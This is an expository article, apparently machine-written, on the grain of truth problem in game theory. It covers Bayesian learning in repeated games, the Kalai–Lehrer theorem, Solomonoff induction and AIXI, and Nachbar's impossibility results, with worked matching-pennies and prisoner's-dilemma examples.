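# The grain of truth problem and universal agents in games

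## What ideas from games, belief and computation are needed?

The grain of truth problem is a problem in game theory about players who learn by Bayesian reasoning. Suppose two players play the same game repeatedly. Each starts with a list of strategies the other might be using, assigns a probability to each strategy, updates the probabilities during play, and chooses the best response to the resulting forecast. Since both players reason this way, each one's forecast should take account of the other's forecast. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) points out that if both tried to do this by simulation, player 1 would simulate player 2 simulating player 1 without end. A useful list therefore has to include the strategies of players who themselves reason from such lists, and it is far from obvious that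 a rich list of this kind exists. The grain of truth problem is to find one. The phrase goes back to the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer, who proved in 1993 that Bayesian players come close to equilibrium if each gives some positive probability to what the others actually do.

### Games and equilibria

The games run for infinitely many rounds. In each round, all players choose actions simultaneously, and each then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A player's history is the record of his own actions, observations and rewards so far. A strategy gives the probability of each action after each history. (Much of the literature comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, and uses "policy" for strategy and "agent" for player.) A player's subjective environment is the game combined with the strategies of all the other players. Given his actions,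 it determines the probabilities of his next observation and reward.

Players care about the whole stream of rewards, but less about those far off. With geometric discounting, the usual choice, a reward *n* rounds away counts γⁿ times as much as the same reward now, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. The value of a strategy is the expected discounted reward, scaled so that it stays between 0 and 1:

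V = (1 − γ) · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

A best response is a strategy with the highest value against the other players' given strategies, and an ε-best response falls short of that value by at most ε. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies; an ε-Nash equilibrium only requires ε-best responses.

Most of the examples use two small games. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and each cell lists player 1's reward first.

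| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium here, because the loser would rather switch. If player 2 shows heads with probability *q*, player 1 earns *q* on average from heads and 1 − *q* from tails, so one side is strictly better for him unless *q* is 1/2. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to toss fair coins. Suppose instead that player 2 shows heads with probability 0.55 while player 1 still tosses a fair coin. Player 1 could raise his average payoff from 0.5 to 0.55 by always showing heads. Player 2 can gain nothing by changing, because player 1's coin is fair. The most either player can gain by switching is therefore 0.05, which makes the pair a 0.05-Nash equilibrium.

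The second game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses the same game with every payoff divided by four, which keeps rewards between 0 and 1 and changes nothing else. In a single round, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but repetition changes this. Suppose player 2 cooperates until player 1 defects, then defects forever, a strategy called a grim trigger. Against it, steady cooperation is worth 3, while immediate defection brings 4 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 4(1 − γ) + γ = 4 − 3γ. Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 1/3 or more, so for patient players two grim triggers form a Nash equilibrium. Two players who always defect also form one, and the definition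 of Nash equilibrium gives no criterion for choosing between the two.

### Beliefs about strategies

A player who does not know the other's strategy can hold a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy in some countable class before play begins. In matching pennies, for example, player 1 might consider only three possibilities for player 2: she always shows heads, she tosses a fair coin, or she alternates, starting with heads. Suppose his prior weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The mixture is the weighted average of the three forecasts, so his probability for heads in the first round is 1/4 + 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

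Now she shows heads. Bayes' rule multiplies each strategy's weight by the probability that strategy gave to heads, then divides by the probability the mixture gave to heads. The weight on "always heads" becomes (1/4 · 1)/(3/4) = 1/3, and the weight on the fair coin becomes (1/2 · 1/2)/(3/4) = 1/3. The revised weights are called the posterior.

| Strategy of player 2 | Prior | After heads | After heads, heads |
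|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Alternate, heads first | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |

After two heads, he predicts a third with probability 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 5/6, and his best action is to show heads. In general, if *w*(P) is the prior weight of a strategy P and P(*x*) is the probability it gives to a history *x*, the mixture is ξ(*x*) = Σ *w*(P)P(*x*), and the posterior weight of P after *x* is *w*(P)P(*x*)/ξ(*x*). By a theorem of Kuhn's, the mixture behaves just like a single strategy, so Wyeth and colleagues can treat a player who is uncertain about an opponent's strategy as facing one opponent who plays the mixture.

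A distribution ξ dominates another distribution P if there is a constant *c* > 0 such that ξ(*x*) ≥ *c*P(*x*) for every finite history *x*. A mixture dominates each member P with *c* = *w*(P), the weight of P in the mixture, because a sum of nonnegative terms is never smaller than any one of them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, uses this to bound the mixture's loss. If a forecaster's loss in each round is minus the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened, then over any number of rounds the mixture's total loss exceeds that of P by at most −log *w*(P). With a weight of 1/4 and logarithms to base 2, player 1's total loss is at most two bits more than that of somebody who knew from the start that player 2 always shows heads.

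The guarantee covers only members of the class. Suppose player 2 repeats heads, heads, tails forever. After three rounds, player 1's posterior puts all its weight on the fair coin, so he keeps forecasting 1/2 although her play is deterministic. For *t* ≥ 3, his mixture gives her first *t* moves probability 1/2 · 2⁻ᵗ, while her actual strategy gives them probability 1, so no constant *c* works for every *t*.

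Dominance is slightly stronger than a learner needs. The truth is absolutely continuous with respect to a belief if every event with positive probability under the truth also has positive probability under the belief, including events that depend on the entire infinite course of play. Leike separates the two conditions with an example that amounts to a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 until the first tails and is fair from then on. A belief that the coin is always fair assigns a run of *t* heads probability (1/2)ᵗ, while the true probability is (2/3)ᵗ. The ratio (3/4)ᵗ shrinks to zero, so dominance fails. Absolute continuity still holds, because tails eventually turns up with probability 1, and from then on the belief and the truth assign the same probabilities. It would fail if the bias were permanent. The event "in the long run more than 60 per cent of tosses are heads" would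 then have probability 1 under the truth and 0 under the belief, even though the belief gives every finite history positive probability.

Leike notes that some authors use "grain of truth" to mean dominance. The property that Wyeth and colleagues define requires more. Whatever strategies from the class the other players use, a player's true subjective environment must be absolutely continuous with respect to his belief about it, and some best response to that belief must belong to the class.

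### What programs can and cannot compute

The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many strategies. Computability theory is useful here because programs are countable, and so are the strategies they can carry out. Restricting the class to these strategies discards almost all strategies in the mathematical sense, just as almost all real numbers are uncomputable. The loss is milder in practice, since Leike observes that current physical theories are computable and that no evidence suggests the universe is otherwise.

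A Turing machine is the standard idealisation of a computer program, with unlimited time and memory, and a probabilistic Turing machine can also flip fair coins. A machine that flips two coins, defects on two heads and otherwise cooperates carries out the strategy "defect with probability 1/4". A program may also run forever without giving an answer. If two tails instead sent this machine into an endless loop, it would defect with probability 1/4, cooperate with probability 1/2 and produce nothing with probability 1/4. It would then compute a semimeasure, a probability assignment that may sum to less than one. Formally, the probability of a history must be at least the sum of the probabilities of its one-step continuations, whereas an ordinary distribution requires equality. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that such programs cannot be kept off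 the list because no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability measures.

Quantities that programs can only approach come in grades.

- A quantity is lower semicomputable if some program produces estimates that rise towards the true value. An example is the probability that a given probabilistic machine halts. Run the machine for *k* steps on every sequence of *k* coin flips, record the share of runs that have halted, and increase *k*. The share never falls, but at no stage does it reveal how much is still to come.
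- A quantity is limit-computable if some program's estimates converge to it, with no known bound on the remaining error. The ratio of two positive halting probabilities is an example. Its estimate goes up when new halting runs appear in the numerator and down when they appear in the denominator.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) compares the limit-computable case to an "anytime algorithm". A user can stop the program at any time and take its current answer, which will be nearly right if the program has run long enough, but the user does not know whether it has.

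### Doing the opposite of the prediction

The chief obstacle to universal prediction is that a computable opponent can defeat any computable predictor by simulating it. Suppose that player 1 in matching pennies uses a computable program *p* to predict player 2's next move. Player 2 can run a copy of *p* and show the side it does not predict. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, constructs a sequence in which each bit is 1 − *p*(preceding bits), starting with 1 − *p*(empty history). The predictor is wrong at every step, and the program that generates the sequence is longer than *p* by no more than a constant. Randomising does not help *p*, because the opponent can estimate its probabilities by simulation and pick the less likely bit, which leaves *p* with a success rate not significantly better than chance.

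This is diagonalisation, which is familiar from Gödel's work in logic. Sterkenburg credits Putnam with using it in 1963 against Carnap's attempt at a universal inductive logic. It shows that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. A mixture over all computable distributions does learn every such sequence, so the mixture cannot be computable. A player who relies on it therefore makes forecasts that no strategy in his own prior could reproduce.

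Sterkenburg shows that even a predictor whose forecasts are only lower semicomputable cannot learn every computable sequence. Suppose a program outputs heads until the predictor's rising estimate for "heads next" passes 1/2, then outputs tails once and starts again. The estimate must pass 1/2 each time, since a predictor that learns every computable sequence must eventually give heads a high probability in an unbroken run. Because the estimate never falls, the final forecast was also above 1/2 when tails came. The predictor therefore goes badly wrong infinitely often on a computable sequence. Limit-computable forecasts avoid this problem, because their estimates can fall back below 1/2 after passing it. But a limit-computable predictor cannot match all other limit-computable predictors, because the original argument applies again one level up, as it does at every higher level of the standard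 hierarchy. Reflective oracles, which the known solution of the grain of truth problem uses, avoid the argument differently, by randomising in just those cases where a program is set up to do the opposite of its own forecast.

Solomonoff's mixture (1964) is the best-known prior of this universal kind. It gives a history *x* the probability M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*), summed over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, so shorter programs get more weight. M is lower semicomputable and dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, including itself, but its forecasts, which are ratios of the form M(*xa*)/M(*x*), are only limit-computable. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, adds actions to this scheme. It holds a simplicity-weighted mixture over all lower semicomputable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward under that mixture.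 According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no agent earns a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by that prior, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent. This standard is harder to apply when the game has a second agent. Leike proves that AIXI is not even limit-computable, because it is so hard to determine whether two actions have exactly equal value. An environment that contains one AIXI therefore lies outside the class that another AIXI considers.

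## Why must a prior include the other players' strategies?

A player whose prior leaves out the opponent's real strategy can keep losing indefinitely. The earlier matching pennies player becomes certain that he faces a fair coin, while player 2 actually repeats heads, heads, tails. Both sides look equally good to him, so he may as well show tails every time, which wins one round in three. If his prior included her pattern, he would soon win every round. Such an omission does not always lead to losses. A player who is sure that his opponent's coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time responds perfectly to somebody who always shows heads, even though his belief gives an endless run of heads probability zero. But he does well only by luck, and a general guarantee needs a condition on the prior.

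### The theorem

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives such a condition. The players repeat the same game infinitely often and see everyone's actions after each round. Each player knows his own payoffs, but not necessarily anyone else's. He starts with a belief about each opponent's strategy, assumes that the opponents choose independently of one another, updates by Bayes' rule and plays a best response. The last assumption, the grain of truth, is that the actual distribution of play is absolutely continuous with respect to the distribution that each player expects.

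Under these assumptions, the players learn to predict one another and end up playing approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. More exactly, for any ε > 0 there is a round T such that, at each later round, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the remaining game has an ε-Nash equilibrium whose probabilities for future play are within ε of the true ones. The players need not share a prior or start in equilibrium.

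Kalai and Lehrer also drew a corollary for players who are unsure of one another's payoffs. In a Harsanyi–Nash equilibrium, the standard solution for such games, each player knows how an opponent with any given payoffs would behave and is unsure only of the payoffs. If the real payoffs have positive prior probability, so does the real strategy. The players therefore end up in an equilibrium of the real game, as if they had known all the payoffs from the start.

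### From accurate forecasts to equilibrium play

The proof begins with a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states that if the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to a belief, then with probability 1 under the truth, the belief's forecasts for the entire future merge with the true ones in total variation. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. Merging therefore covers events such as "she will defect at some point", as well as the next move.

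This happens because of how the ratio Z = ξ(*x*)/P(*x*) behaves, where ξ is the belief, P the truth and *x* the history so far. Under P, the expected next value of Z is never larger than its present value. A nonnegative quantity with this property converges with probability 1, and absolute continuity ensures that the limit is not zero. The belief's probability for any continuation, divided by the true probability, equals the later value of Z divided by the present one. Once Z is close to its limit, this quotient is close to 1.

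In the matching pennies example, suppose player 2 always shows heads, a strategy with prior weight 1/4. Z is 3/4 after one round, 3/8 after two and 5/16 after three, and falls towards 1/4. After ten rounds Z is about 0.2505, so player 1 assigns probability 0.25/0.2505, or 99.8 per cent, to player 2 showing heads in every future round.

Each player now best-responds to a forecast that is nearly correct about what will happen if he sticks to his strategy. This is a subjective equilibrium. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines its approximate form by two conditions: each player's strategy is a best response to his own belief, and the play he expects is within ε of the true play in total variation. The second condition doesn't cover what the others would do after an action he never takes. His beliefs about that can be wrong, and the paper points out that nothing he observes will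 ever contradict them. Yet he relies on them whenever he judges that an alternative is worse.

Suppose that both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma use the same conciliatory strategy: defect until the other cooperates, then switch to a grim trigger. Each gives the other's real strategy a prior weight of 1/20 and "always defect" the remaining 19/20. With γ = 0.9, and leaving out the scaling factor 1 − γ, permanent mutual defection yields 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A player who tries cooperating gets 0 in that round, then 3 per round against the conciliatory strategy, for a total of 27, or 1 per round against "always defect", for a total of 9. The expected total is 27/20 + 9 · 19/20 = 9.9, which is less than 10, so neither player tries it. Both hypotheses predict the defections that follow, so the weights never change.

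These players predict each other perfectly and best-respond to their beliefs, yet each could raise his payoff from 10 to 27 by cooperating first, so their strategies are far from a Nash equilibrium. Their actions, however, are exactly those of two players who always defect, whose strategies do form an equilibrium.

The last step of the proof generalises this observation. In *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, Kalai and Lehrer showed that under perfect monitoring (everyone sees all actions), play in a subjective equilibrium approximates play in a Nash equilibrium. One can construct the matching Nash equilibrium by keeping everyone's behaviour on the actual path and changing only how the others react to a deviation, so that they do what the deviator expected. In the example, each player would defect until the other cooperates, then switch to a grim trigger with probability 1/20 and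 otherwise defect for good. Against this strategy, the experiment is worth 9.9, so refusing it is a true best response.

The theorem's assumptions make this construction possible. The others can react to a deviation only if they observe it. Because the deviator believed that they act independently, they can do what he expected without coordinating. If a player did not know his own payoffs, he might wrongly believe that an untried action yields a payoff of zero, and no change in the others' strategies could make that belief true.

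The theorem therefore predicts the observed play, but not how the players would react to something new. If player 1 cooperated once by accident, his conciliatory opponent would cooperate in reply, while her counterpart in the constructed equilibrium would most likely keep defecting.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends this argument to agents based on language models, which behave more like samplers from a posterior than like exact maximisers of expected reward. Kang proves that such agents come close to equilibrium along the path of realised play, provided the game is not an adversarial one such as rock-paper-scissors. But the proof assumes a grain of truth, as the original theorem did, so it does not settle which priors have one.

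### How small a grain is enough

A very small prior weight is enough for good predictions. Suppose that the belief ξ is a mixture in which the truth P has weight *w*. By dominance, ln(P(*x*)/ξ(*x*)) is never more than ln(1/*w*), and neither is its expected value under P. That expected value splits into a sum with one term per round, namely the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the forecast, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The squared error of a forecast, summed over the possible actions, is never larger than this divergence. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, set out these inequalities, which together give

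expected total squared error ≤ ln(1/*w*).

The bound does not depend on the number of rounds. If the opponent's strategy has a prior weight of one in a thousand, the total is at most ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. In a game with two actions, a forecast that is off by 0.1 has squared error 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. An argument in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* then bounds the expected number of rounds with an error at least that large by 6.9/0.02, or about 345. Cutting the weight to one in a million only doubles the bound, but there is no bound if the weight is zero.

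For an opponent who does not randomise, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a more intuitive bound, which is that the probabilities the player assigns to wrong moves add up to at most ln(1/*w*). In the "always heads" example, player 1's successive probabilities for tails are 1/4, 1/2, 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on. They add up to about 1.13, which is below the bound of ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

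Neither version gives a date by which the errors will end. The guarantee also depends heavily on exact updating. Li and Teng consider a predictor that only approximates the mixture, with a divergence of η bits between the two. Their bound on its total squared error is about 1.1 · (log₂(1/*w*) + η/*w*). For a weight of one in a thousand and η = 0.1, this raises the limit from 6.9 to about 121. They also prove that, for a universal mixture like Solomonoff's, an approximation can add error of order η/*w* in infinitely many environments. The added error averages only order η when environments are weighted by the prior, so it is concentrated on opponents the player considered improbable.

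### A class that contains its own best responses

So far we have taken the players' strategies as given and required the prior to cover them. But players choose their strategies by best-responding to their priors, so a class of hypotheses must also contain the best responses to priors over that class. Wyeth and colleagues discuss a small class with this property that goes back to Kalai and Lehrer. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, let *g*ₜ be the strategy that cooperates until round *t* or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. Then *g*₁ always defects, and *g*_∞ is the ordinary grim trigger.

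Suppose player 1 is certain that player 2 uses one of these strategies and has some prior over *t*. Once either player has defected, player 2 will defect in every later round, so player 1's best reply is to do the same. Until then, both players have always cooperated, so player 1 only has to decide when to defect first, if ever. Each possible decision corresponds to one of the strategies *g*ₜ, so the class contains a best response whatever his prior is.

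When should he defect? Let the discount factor be 0.9, and suppose that player 2 is sure to cooperate today and will defect tomorrow with probability *p*, provided he cooperates today. Defecting now earns 4 today and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + 9 = 13. If he waits one round, he earns 3 today, then 4 tomorrow if she still cooperates or 1 if she does not, and 1 per round after that:

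3 + 0.9 · (4 − 3*p*) + 8.1 = 14.7 − 2.7*p*.

This is more than 13 when *p* is below 1.7/2.7, or about 0.63, so one more round of cooperation is worthwhile even if she is somewhat more likely than not to defect tomorrow.

When *p* is above 0.63, the answer depends on the rest of his prior. Leike and colleagues describe the best response as cooperating until the probability of an approaching defection passes some constant, but no single constant fits every prior. Suppose *p* is 0.7. If he puts the other 30 per cent on *g*_∞, he should still cooperate today and continue for as long as she does, which is worth 3 + 0.9 · (0.3 · 30 + 0.7 · 9) = 16.77. If he puts it on a defection one day later, he should defect now. Either way, he ends up playing some *g*ₜ. Two players who reason like this both have a grain of truth, and Leike and colleagues conclude that they either cooperate forever or both defect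 forever from some round on.

Leike and colleagues add that the property fails once the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous action. For example, it fails under a prior that puts 80 per cent on "always defect" and 20 per cent on tit-for-tat.

| Player 1's strategy | Against "always defect" | Against tit-for-tat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
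| Always defect (*g*₁) | 10 | 13 | 10.6 |
| Grim trigger (*g*_∞) | 9 | 30 | 13.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 | 13.2 |
| Defect once, then cooperate if she cooperated in round 1 | 10 | 28.3 | 13.66 |

The remaining strategies *g*ₜ do worse than the grim trigger here, because they eventually stop cooperating with tit-for-tat. The plan in the last row is best because an opening defection protects player 1 against the probable defector, and player 2's first move shows him which opponent he has. If it is tit-for-tat, he can restore cooperation by accepting a payoff of 0 for one round. No strategy in the class does this, because tit-for-tat never opens with a defection and a grim trigger that has begun to defect never returns to cooperation. The result would still hold if the prior included the other grim triggers. Spreading 0.1 per cent of the probability over them cannot close a gap of 0.46, since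 no total payoff exceeds 40.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that adding the missing strategy to the class can leave another one missing. The larger class changes player 2's belief about player 1, so her best response may become a strategy outside player 1's class. Adding that strategy changes player 1's belief, and the same problem can recur. The class therefore has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best responses to beliefs over it.

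### The formal problem

Wyeth and colleagues state the grain of truth property for a class of strategies Π and a class of games G. For every game in G and every choice of strategies from Π by the other players, player *i*'s subjective environment μᵢ must be absolutely continuous with respect to his belief ξᵢ, and Π must contain a best response to ξᵢ. He must hold this belief before he knows which strategies the others chose.

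The strong grain of truth property keeps the second condition and tightens the first. The belief must be an explicit mixture, ξᵢ = Σ *w*ᵢ(ν)ν, with a positive weight on every environment ν in some class, and μᵢ must belong to that class. Then μᵢ(*x*) ≤ ξᵢ(*x*)/*w*ᵢ(μᵢ) for every *x*, so ξᵢ dominates μᵢ and the logarithmic bound on prediction errors applies. The weak property guarantees merging but gives no such bound. For example, a belief in a fair coin satisfies the weak property for the coin that is biased only until its first tails, but not the strong property, because the biased coin is not a component of the belief.

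Wyeth and colleagues need only the weak property for convergence in a known repeated game. For unknown games they use the strong property, but apply its second condition to players who use Thompson sampling instead of to exact best responders. A player using Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis from the posterior and acts on it for a while.

By itself, the definition is easy to satisfy. Any Nash equilibrium satisfies it if each player's class contains only his equilibrium strategy. Every player is then certain, correctly, of what the others will do, and his own strategy is a best response. Wyeth and colleagues call this solution trivial because it need not involve any learning. The theorem was also meant to explain how players come to expect the same equilibrium, and this solution assumes that they already do. Two players who are certain of mutual defection satisfy the definition, and so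 do two who are certain of grim triggers. But if a player from the first pair meets one from the second, each sees a move in round 1 that he had considered impossible.

The class of grim triggers leaves some room for learning and has the strong property for every prior with positive weights. But it covers only one known game, and adding a single ordinary strategy, such as tit-for-tat, can make the class lose the property.

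At the other extreme, no belief can cover the class of all strategies, because for any belief, some strategy always plays a move that is least likely under that belief. If player 2 uses that strategy in matching pennies, the belief gives her first *t* moves a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. It therefore gives her complete sequence of moves probability zero, although she is certain to produce it. Absolute continuity fails, whether or not the belief is a mixture over a countable list.

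A satisfactory class of strategies must be small enough for one prior to cover but large enough to be interesting, which Wyeth and colleagues take to mean including at least every computable strategy. Nachbar's theorems of 1997 and 2005 show that many natural candidates cannot also contain their own best responses.

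## Why do rich priors exclude their own best responses?

When a class of hypotheses lacks a player's best response, adding it tends not to solve the problem. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996; published in 1997) shows why with an example in matching pennies. Each player gives positive weight to three strategies for the other: always heads, always tails and a fair coin. Suppose player 2 shows heads in round 1. Player 1 should then show heads in every later round, because either she always shows heads or she is tossing a coin, in which case his choice makes no difference. One best response for him is therefore to repeat her first move forever. Similarly, her best response is to show the opposite of his first move forever. Neither strategy is among the original three.

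If both open with heads, player 1 keeps showing heads while player 2 switches to tails, so he loses every round from the second onwards. Her switch rules out both constant strategies, so he becomes certain that she is tossing a fair coin, and nothing he sees afterwards gives him a reason to change.

Suppose player 1 now adds player 2's actual strategy to his hypotheses, in two versions, one for each side she could show first. If both players show the same side in round 1, he can no longer tell whether she will keep to that side or switch for good. He finds out in round 2, so from round 3 on his best response is to repeat her second move, not her first. Player 2's hypotheses about him therefore lack his new best response, even if she has just added the old one. Nachbar concludes that further additions only make the best response more complicated, provided that the enlarged class still favours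 neither player and no particular action. Eventually the class becomes so large that no prior lets a player learn to predict all its members.

### Including every program

A prior that gives positive weight to every strategy a program can carry out does not end the regress, because in matching pennies no deterministic program is a best response to it. Suppose player 1 holds such a prior and some deterministic program *s* is a best response. Player 2 can run *s* on the history so far and show the opposite side. Her strategy is also a program, so his prior gives it positive weight and he learns to predict it. Before long he expects, correctly, to lose nearly every round if he keeps playing *s*. Flipping a fair coin would win half of them on average whatever she did, so *s* is not a best response.

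Player 1's program still falls short of a best response if it randomises. Player 2 can hold him to winning about half the rounds by showing the side that his program is less likely to choose. But her moves are deterministic and he learns to predict them, so he could win almost every round by matching them. Nachbar proves that in matching pennies, for small enough ε, no program, with or without coin tosses, stays within ε of the best response after every history that player 1 considers possible.

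Computing the prior is a bigger obstacle than planning. If a program could list the hypotheses and their weights, another program could compute a nearly best response by updating the weights and planning far enough ahead, since discounting makes the distant future negligible. However, no program can list all the computable strategies without also listing programs that sometimes fail to answer. A player with a computable prior can respond to it almost optimally, but that prior must leave out some computable strategies, and the player's opponent may be using one of them.

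AIXI's class contains every lower semicomputable environment, meaning every environment for which a program can produce rising lower bounds that converge to the probability of each percept. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes the assumption that this class contains the true environment as rather weak, because the class is so large. The assumption is reasonable for one agent in a computable world, but it fails if the world contains a second AIXI. A program would have to produce such bounds for the second agent's actions. AIXI picks one definite action, so the bound for that action would eventually pass 1/2 and reveal the choice. AIXI would then be computable, which it is not. Enlarging the class to include a second AIXI would probably just move the problem to the agent that uses the larger class, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, as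 Leike and colleagues observe.

### Nachbar's theorem

The argument about programs needs only a strategy for player 2 that does the opposite of player 1's, and a prior that lets player 1 learn to predict that strategy. Nachbar generalised this to a theorem about strategies of any kind, first in the 1997 paper and then more generally in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003), which appeared in print in 2005. The later version covers players who both randomise and optimise only approximately, a case the earlier paper had largely left open. The theorem concerns two sets of strategies, one for each player, which we can think of as the strategies that the opponent takes seriously. Four conditions on these sets cannot all hold at once.

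- Learnability: whenever both players use strategies from their sets, each player's forecasts for the next round become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds.
- Caution and symmetry: take any deterministic strategy for player 1 in his set, and any rule that assigns one of player 2's actions to each of his, such as "heads to tails and tails to heads". Player 2's set must contain a deterministic strategy that, against his, plays the assigned action in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The same must hold with the players exchanged.
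- Purity: for every randomising strategy in a set, the set also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability ξ.
- Consistency: for every ε > 0, each player's set contains a strategy that is an ε-best response to his belief after every history he considers possible.

Which games the theorem covers depends on how patient the players are. If they are impatient enough, the conditions conflict in every game where neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. The conditions conflict at every level of patience if each player's pure maxmin payoff is below his minmax payoff. The pure maxmin payoff is the most he can guarantee himself with a single fixed action. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold him to when he knows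 the probabilities of her actions and plays a best response. In matching pennies, the pure maxmin payoff is 0 and the minmax payoff is 1/2. The pure maxmin payoff is also below the minmax payoff in rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games.

In matching pennies, the proof starts with an arbitrary strategy in player 1's set. Purity implies that the set also contains a deterministic strategy *s* built from actions that the original strategy takes with probability above ξ. Caution and symmetry imply that player 2's set contains a strategy that shows the opposite of *s* in almost every round, which Nachbar calls an evil twin of *s*. By learnability, player 1 would learn to predict the twin. He would then expect almost nothing from continuing with *s*, while a best response to any belief yields at least 1/2 per round. So *s* is far from optimal, and the original strategy cannot be nearly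 optimal either, because it takes the same bad actions with probability above ξ. This holds for every strategy in player 1's set, so consistency fails.

The proof also gives the size of the shortfall. With γ = 0.9 and no scaling, total reward is at most 10, and *s* eventually falls short of a best response by about 5. If *s* always takes the original strategy's most likely action, ξ can be anything below 1/2, and Nachbar's inequalities then imply that the original strategy falls short by at least 0.25 after some history that player 1 considers possible.

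Neither version of the theorem applies to the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is dominant and the pure maxmin and minmax payoffs are both 1. But the class of grim triggers no longer contained its own best responses once tit-for-tat was added, so a class can fail for reasons that the theorem does not cover.

Fictitious play, a well-known learning rule, lacks consistency. Each player believes that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. A player who starts with a uniform prior over the bias gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*h* + *t* + 2) after *h* heads and *t* tails, and plays a best response to whichever side is more likely. The set of all such coins satisfies the other three conditions, but the best response depends on past play, so it is not in the set. Nachbar remarks that it is as though each player were certain of being the more sophisticated of the two.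 In matching pennies this does little harm, since the long-run frequencies match those of the equilibrium even though typically neither player randomises. In some larger games, play cycles in a way that would be obvious to an outside observer but that the players never detect.

### Which condition should go?

None of the four conditions follows from Bayesian rationality alone. A player can update correctly and play a best response that is not in any player's prior. Consistency matters for explaining why players learn to predict each other, because without it optimal play may fall outside what they can learn.

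Under the consistency principle, a player should consider possible for her opponent whatever is optimal for herself. Nachbar shows that no belief satisfies a strong form of this principle in a version of the game of chicken. The players earn 10 and 9 if they choose different actions, and either 0 each or 1 each, depending on the action, if they choose the same one. The opponent's natural counterpart of a deterministic strategy *s* is *s* itself. Two players who both use *s* always choose the same action and earn at most 1 per round, while the minmax payoff is 5. So *s* cannot be a best response to any belief that lets a player learn to predict an opponent who also uses *s*. This holds for every deterministic strategy, and every belief has a deterministic best response. Therefore, whatever a player believes, she has a best response that she could not learn to predict if her opponent used it.

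Nachbar defends learnability with an argument about how people form priors. A player who thinks a strategy is possible should give some probability to strategies very close to it, and should not later wish he had started with a different prior. Nachbar admits that this argument fits poorly with discounting, because a player who cares little about the distant future has little reason to prepare for it.

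The argument for purity is that a strategy that randomises is more complicated than one that always takes the first strategy's most likely action, so a player who considers the randomising strategy should also consider the simpler one. A set that contains only the strategy of tossing a fair coin violates the condition. Players may plausibly think this way, but it is hard to see why a rational player must.

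Caution and symmetry is the condition that Nachbar seems most willing to give up. The condition is natural because relabelling a program's outputs takes only a few extra lines of code, and a prudent player should not overlook such a trivial variation. But it ignores payoffs, which he concedes a prudent player might reasonably take into account. Without the condition, players can both predict each other and optimise only if their priors exclude certain strategies from the outset, which amounts to assuming part of the equilibrium that learning was meant to explain. Not every departure from symmetry helps, either. Suppose player 1's set consists of the deterministic strategies that machines with finite memory can carry out, and player 2's consists of those that any deterministic program can carry out. These sets are asymmetric, but consistency still fails whenever learnability holds.

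### The objection to absolute continuity

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that each player's belief covers the truth in the sense of absolute continuity. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) argue in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. They support this argument with a new proof, based on bets, that beliefs merge. Suppose one observer is sure that a coin is fair and another is sure that it lands heads with probability 0.6. The first pays the second 9 whenever it lands heads and receives 11 whenever it lands tails. The first expects to gain 0.5 · 11 − 0.5 · 9 = 1 per toss, and the second expects to gain 0.6 · 9 − 0.4 · 11 = 1. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of winning an average of 1 per toss in the long run and considers it impossible for the other to win.

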